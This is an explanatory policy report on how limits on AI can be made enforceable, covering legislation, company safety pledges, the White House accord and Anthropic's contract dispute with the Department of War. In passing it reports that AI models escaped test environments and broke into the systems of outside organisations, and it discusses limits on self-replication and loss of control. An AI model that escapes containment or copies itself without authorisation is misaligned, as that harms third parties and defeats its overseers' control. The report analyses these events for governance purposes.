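# Enforcing red lines on AI: which institutions have the authority, and what they can do with it

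## What makes a limit on AI enforceable

A red line on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on the development, use or behavior of AI that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. In 2018 the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society initiative, called for bans on secret profiling and on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 put several bans into law. Companies, legislators and campaigns such as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* have since announced many more limits. Most of these announcements do not specify who could enforce the limits, or with what powers.

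Ordinary regulation allows an activity if it meets certain conditions. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reserves red lines for harms that no safeguard can sufficiently reduce because they are inherent in the system's purpose.

A use limit restricts what people do with AI, such as a ban on governments using it for mass surveillance of public spaces or on militaries letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. A behaviour limit restricts what an AI system itself does, even when a user tells it to do otherwise. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI, gives several examples, including that a system must not break into other computers or autonomously copy itself. Some subjects, such as surveillance, fall under both. A use limit would stop a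 city from deploying AI to watch its streets. A behaviour limit, as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes it, would stop a household's AI agent from tracking the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asked it to for security.

The distinction between use limits and behaviour limits matters for enforcement because different people have to comply. Anyone can obey a use limit by not using the system in the prohibited way. A behaviour limit falls mainly on the developer, who has to build and test the system to stay within it. Legislators and officials have mostly written use limits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability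 (what a system is able to do) and 13 a harmful outcome. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can act against a use only after somebody has misused the system.

### Declared, binding and enforced

Public debate often confuses three claims about a limit: that someone has declared it, that it is legally binding, and that an authority enforces it in practice. For example, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), proposed for the US House of Representatives in June 2026, contained a "sense of Congress" that the government should work with AI companies on research to control self-replication and similar abilities. Had Congress adopted it, this declaration would have recorded an opinion without requiring any company to act.

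A limit on AI is binding if breaching it also breaches a law or a contract. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, on subjects from risk assessment to incident reporting, are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, national strategies and bills that have not passed.

Even a legally binding limit is enforced only if an authority finds breaches and acts on them. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the same dataset, 27 include no means of detecting a breach. These tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, where enforcement depends on a complaint, ordinary police work or bad publicity. Conversely, a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that the recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", although it has no legal force. Their compliance presumably depends on the ministry keeping its other forms of leverage.

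Several kinds of institution make limits binding and apply them. A legislature, such as the US Congress, passes statutes that can forbid an act, fix a penalty and set up an agency. The executive, meaning a president or government and the ministries below it, carries out the statutes, directs its own officials and decides what the state buys. A regulator is a specialised agency with delegated authority, meaning power that the legislature gives it by statute, within stated bounds. It may write detailed rules, inspect, license and fine. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths. Courts act only when someone brings them a dispute. They decide whether a party broke the law and can award damages or issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.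 In many countries they can also strike down a limit that its maker had no power to set. Treaty bodies administer agreements between states. They may inspect and report, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, but they seldom have direct power over a company, so each state has to write the treaty's limits into its own law.

### The six parts of an enforceable limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to police international AI agreements, divides such an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance. For limits in general a finer division is more useful. An enforceable limit is one that a body with legal authority can apply to a party that breaks it, with a sanction or a court order. It needs:

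1. a rule precise enough for an outsider to judge whether someone has broken it;
2. a named party that must obey the rule;
3. a body with legal authority over that party;
4. a way to detect a breach;
5. someone entitled to start a case, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person;
6. a sanction or order strong enough to change what the party does.

For the limit "no AI system may copy itself without human authorisation", most of a rule exists, but only parts of the necessary authority and means of detection do, and none of the other elements that would make the limit enforceable.

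A ban on AI systems copying themselves without authorisation is fairly enforceable because copying is an identifiable act. *AI governance through global red lines* contrasts it with "power-seeking", where a regulator would have to tell a harmful grab for resources from a harmless attempt to do a task well. Some cases of copying would still be hard to judge. An AI agent that starts a second instance of its own model to share work has arguably copied itself, and it is unclear whether a user who told it to finish the job by any means has authorised that. Published versions of the limit also differ. The World Economic Forum version forbids the act of copying, while the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would forbid developing a system capable of it, so a model that could copy itself but never has would breach only the second.

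A loosely worded limit can also cover too much. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the term to any system that someone could easily modify to match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. An opinion article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, and that its sponsors acknowledge this. If that is right, a court would have to treat ordinary products as illegal or invent a narrower test.

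The sample limit does not say who must obey it. Its grammatical subject is an AI system, and no court can fine or imprison software. A legislature would have to choose between the developer, the company that deploys the system and the person who runs it, each of whom controls different things. The AI assessment framework of the Australian state of New South Wales is an official text that includes limits on self-replication. It is mandatory for the state's own agencies but places no duty on developers. An agency runs the assessment itself, which takes 15 minutes according to Digital NSW, the government office that publishes it.

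Some of the authority needed to enforce limits on AI already exists. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control over a model is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess under the Code. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether to proceed and sends the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market. The AI Office can examine that report, but a duty to assess the risk falls far short of a ban on self-copying.

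In the United States, the relevant powers are still proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. A separate bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* from the Office of Rep. Sherman, would fund research into monitoring for and preventing AI self-replication. This research might one day help with detection, but the bill would not prohibit anything.

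For now, detection depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The announcement prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Break-ins like these are easier to notice than copying because they have a victim. If a model quietly copied itself onto rented servers, people outside the company might have no reason to investigate.

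Of the 127 prohibitions in the 20 jurisdictions, 56% have no provision for detecting a breach. Of the rest, over half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and Schwab and colleagues found an outside monitor in only 14%, or about eight prohibitions. Eleven jurisdictions have a public institute that tests AI models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

Nobody has the legal right to bring a case just because a model copied itself. If the model broke into a server, the owner might sue or a prosecutor might bring charges under ordinary computer-crime law. Those laws would probably not cover a copy on servers that someone had paid for in the usual way.

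There is no sanction for self-copying as such. One could resemble the penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill, which include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. If a model were already copying itself, such an order would be more useful than any prison term, as long as someone could still carry it out. The bill was still in committee in November 2026.

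### Deterrence and prior approval

A sanction deters when a breach costs more than it earns. For a firm that weighs only money, the basic condition is

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer stands to gain $300 million by releasing a model in breach of a limit, that the penalty is $600 million, and that the chance of being caught and penalised is 20%. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 600, or $120 million. The breach therefore pays, by $180 million on average, and it goes on paying until the chance passes 50%. If the chance stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion.

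The chance p is the product of three others, because someone has to notice the breach, someone has to bring a case, and the case has to succeed. If these chances are 50%, 80% and 50% (invented again), p is 20%. A heavy penalty therefore does little to enforce a ban with no means of detection, where p may be close to zero. Confiscating the gain also helps. If the developer in the example had to give up its $300 million on top of the penalty, it would be risking $900 million, and the breach would stop being profitable once p passed one third. The Sanders and Casar bill provides for this kind of forfeiture.

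The condition does not include harm to other people. That is tolerable when a court can order repair or compensation afterwards and each penalty discourages the next offender, but not when the harm is irreversible. Some breaches will happen even under a well-chosen penalty, because people misjudge their chances and because a developer can breach a behaviour limit while sincerely believing that its safeguards will hold. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that neither fines nor criminal penalties can deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control. That may be too strong, since the prospect of prison could still make executives more careful beforehand. But after such a loss there might be no authority left to impose the penalty, and no later case for it to influence.

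The condition also fails when the penalty exceeds what the firm can pay. A developer worth $2 billion that faces a $50 billion fine for a catastrophe can lose only $2 billion. If it has a 20% chance of incurring the fine, its expected penalty is $400 million, and any larger gain makes the breach worthwhile. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, though insurers' capital is also finite. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that in September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna was planning the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that would require companies to have extensive liability cover before releasing a model.

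These two failures make the case for prior approval, under which a developer needs a licence or certificate before it may release a system. The developer then carries the burden of proof. It might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Nuclear regulation also works this way, and an operator must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before starting a plant. The World Economic Forum paper predicts that later penalties will remain the normal tool for use limits, and that a mixture of prior requirements and later penalties will suit behaviour limits. Prior approval still depends on penalties to deter firms from releasing systems without a licence. But an unlicensed commercial release is much easier to spot than a dangerous tendency inside a model, so the firm is more likely to be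 penalised.

Approval at the point of release can come too late, since the break-ins of July 2026 happened during developers' own tests. Khanna's bill would have a federal agency license training as well as deployment, with independent auditors stationed inside the companies. It is also uncertain what developers could prove. *AI governance through global red lines* concedes that developers of systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a given red line. A strict regulator would have to refuse them all. The article accepts this because it holds that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can currently achieve. A legislature unwilling to go that far would have to accept weaker evidence, and some of the systems it approved would cross the line.

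## Company pledges and the White House accord

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, set many of the limits on those models. A company can adopt such a limit quickly because it needs nobody's permission. It chooses the wording and can usually change it later. Its own staff judge whether it has complied, since they hold the test results and training records. The pledge itself carries no legal penalty for a breach.

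A company that breaks a promise may still lose customers, or researchers who joined because of it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how recruitment can spread good practice. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure works only if outsiders can tell whether a company keeps its promises. It is probably weakest when a company has the most to gain from breaking one, for example when a rival is about to release a better model.

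Governments have several times persuaded companies to make joint pledges. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined that September. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, protect themselves against intruders and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No agency was ever responsible for enforcing the commitments, but some of the promised practices became normal anyway. By late 2026, thezvi notes, the major developers were testing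 their models before release, though he doubts that a bad result would stop them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was close to a red line, except that each company set its own thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the largest American developers met the deadline, but several other signatories missed it and faced no penalty.

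### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable. If a model reached a level before the measures were ready, Anthropic would pause. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, called this an implicit requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The commitment survived several revisions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

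Under version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The limit now depended on what rivals did, so it was no longer a red line.

Anthropic gave political and competitive reasons. It had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation, and it said that AI had advanced quickly while federal politicians had failed to agree on rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy document, PC Gamer reports, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections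 would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The competitive argument is coherent, but it applies to almost any burdensome limit that a company adopts alone. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing would hurt most when rivals are close behind. If Anthropic is right, such a promise will tend to fail in the circumstances it was meant for.

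Anthropic's own rules allowed the change. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But many outsiders had understood the policy as a promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has largely given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

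In exchange, version 3.0 offers more disclosure. Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to have outside experts without major conflicts of interest review its risk reports. The company still edits the roadmap and assesses its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and decided that it had passed, and nobody else had the authority to say that it had failed. It may well have passed, and publishing the original wording lets readers see what it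 had promised.

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months after arguing against unilateral commitments, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had pushed back pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

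This is less of a reversal than it seems. The old policy committed Anthropic in advance to a pause of unknown length, under conditions it could not foresee. In November the company chose a delay whose minimum cost it already knew, and which it can end whenever it decides it has done enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic's delay is voluntary for now.

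The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because the company's other research continues while the training run is on hold. The group expects a larger effect from another measure in the essay, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If that wait applied throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the group predicts that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates don't account for Anthropic's stated reason for the six-week delay, which was to allow time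 for work on security. That work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay happened. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar criticism of earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

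OpenAI published a broader declaration on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A company could sincerely keep this commitment for years while disagreeing with everyone else about whether control was at risk.

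### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that day Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. All the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments.

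The accord has four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed dates for putting the layers in place, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company should do | Dates agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
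| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports of the team and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Most of this is procedure. The only provision that resembles a red line is the first layer's behaviour limit, which bars models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had already done this.

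The accord says that companies "should" implement the four layers, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. In a closing passage, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories call themselves "committed to doing this". The difference hardly matters legally. Although Trump called the accord "morally binding", an article in the National Law Review explains that it creates no federal requirement, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

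Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group. It is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. It can ask the companies about their progress and embarrass any that fall behind, but the accord gives it no power to do more if a company misses a deadline.

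Detecting a breach would depend mainly on the external auditor, whom the company chooses and pays. The National Law Review article notes that the accord sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The signatories also do not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Six rivals signing together could in principle answer Kaplan's objection to acting alone, but only if each could see that the others were complying, which is harder if audit results are not published.

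One argument for the accord is that it was quick. The signatories agreed to it over a lunch of nearly two hours, while the Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in November. But they agreed only to a page of general principles, and several of the companies had already promised to use independent evaluators.

A better argument is that the companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack, and that detailed government rules could soon be out of date. For that reason, the National Law Review article suggests that a duty to have effective controls, and to let independent parties test them, may stay useful longer than rules on how to build a model. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

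The accord could also become a template for law. Its signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Congress could turn each layer into a duty and have regulators set minimum standards for auditors, as the National Law Review article proposes. Voluntary commitments have shaped law before. thezvi, a critic of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, credits the original version with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then codified the idea.

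Critics doubt that the accord will have much effect. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety themselves and face no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, so an auditor would have no fixed standard to apply. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of the industry, noted that it doesn't call for a slowdown, although Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had all supported pacing AI development earlier that month.

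Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objects to the whole approach. He told NEPM that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. The deterrence condition leaves out the same harm, and a voluntary audit does not add it. Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily, as OpenAI did the day before the signing when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But that was one company's decision on one occasion, and Pascal's argument is about what happens when companies do not hold back.

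Much therefore depends on whether the accord leads to legislation or replaces it. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were introducing mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Both facts favour the critics' reading for now. Amodei, one of the signatories, has since sided with the critics on the main point. In his November essay, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and called for a government power to block dangerous models.

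### How a pledge can gain legal force

A voluntary pledge can still have legal consequences if it turns out to be false. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for a certain danger before release, then skips the test, the FTC could use the advertisement as evidence against it. State attorneys general have similar powers.

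The Federal Trade Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and breaching the order can bring large fines. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken the order. An AI safety pledge could in principle become enforceable in the same way.

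Deception law, however, punishes false statements, not dangerous conduct. A company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has not misled anyone about its current practices. Promises about the future are even harder to enforce, because a company can honestly change its plans, and the agency might have to show that the company never meant to keep its word.

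Investors can also hold a company to account for what it says about its pledges. Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October 2026 before its shares were listed on 19 November, disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches points out. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue the company if the registration statement contains a materially false claim, and they need not prove that it intended to deceive them. Tech Trenches is scornful of Anthropic's announcement but accepts that the company did delay something, because lying in a prospectus is legally risky. The threat of a lawsuit made a pledge that outsiders could not verify somewhat more credible.

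But investors can recover only their own losses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports, although an index provider was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy. If the company quietly cancelled the delay and the share price didn't fall, shareholders would have little to claim, even if the cancellation put others in danger. The risk of lawsuits may also encourage companies to make vaguer pledges. US courts often treat general statements of aspiration as too vague for investors to rely on, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "aim to" over a firm date.

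A statute can do more by requiring a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as SB 53 does in California. The company still writes the framework, but the state can penalise departures from it. Anthropic, however, produced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as evidence that a developer will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and another "for real". If so, the state may be unable to enforce the promises that attract the most public attention, unless legislators also specify what the legal document must contain.

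## Limits written into contracts: Anthropic and the Department of War

A developer can also give a limit legal force by writing it into its contracts. Unlike a pledge, which restrains only the company that makes it, a contract term restrains the buyer, who accepts it to get the product. AI companies commonly do this through a usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with a model.

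A contract provides several parts of an enforceable limit. It names the party that must obey, states the rule as precisely as its drafters choose, and gives the supplier the right to sue. If the buyer breaks a term, the supplier can stop selling, seek damages and sometimes obtain an injunction. But the buyer must first agree to the term, and a buyer that dislikes it can go to a competitor. The term binds nobody outside the agreement, and outsiders can rarely enforce it. If a police force promised a company not to track protesters with its model and then did so, the protesters would be harmed, but normally only the company could sue for the breach, and it might have lost nothing.

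Suppliers have even less power when the customer is the US government. Federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, and a supplier that alleges a breach can generally claim only money, not a court order requiring the agency to perform the contract. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can also bar a supplier from other contracts and, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, require companies to accept orders needed for national defense. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, threatened to use both powers against Anthropic because of two terms in a usage policy.

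### The two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the latter as warfare in which a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

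Anthropic had almost no way to detect a breach of either restriction. It could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov gave them, and this monitoring could not block anything. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", and compliance depended on the department's good faith.

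For a time the department seemed content with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's platforms. The department now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two.

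Dario Amodei argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei's technical argument was that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also made a political argument, that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A supplier is well placed to judge what its product can do reliably, but it has no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate.

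On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Under this policy no supplier could hold the department to limits stricter than the law, so the dispute now involved more than one company.

The distrust grew when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Michael took the question as a challenge to the military's use of the model. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

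### The deadline and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It is uncertain whether the Act authorizes this. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

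Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As worded, this ban applied even to a contractor that used Claude only for work unrelated to defense.

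Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department, three days after Hegseth had said that he had other vendors. The timing alone shows that a contract term can do little when the buyer has alternatives. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater", though he was speaking as a competitor who had just lost the customer.

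The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the department exclude a supplier from its national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies more generally refuse a supplier's information technology and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the agency. On the morning of 4 March, Michael still sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

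Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other clients linked to the department by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. The measures penalized Anthropic, which had set the limit, before anyone had broken it. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

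Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress has given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review exclusions under Section 4713. Its other claims went to Judge Lin's court in San Francisco. On 26 March she suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military was using Claude in that war even after the talks had collapsed.

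### Two statutes and two rulings

The final rulings came a month apart and went opposite ways.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date and judges | 27 August 2026, Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
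| Less intrusive measures | The department showed no sign of having considered any | The department could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
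| Outcome | Designation and directives blocked | Exclusion upheld |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Lin read this as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms and offered to help the department move to another supplier. In her view, a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

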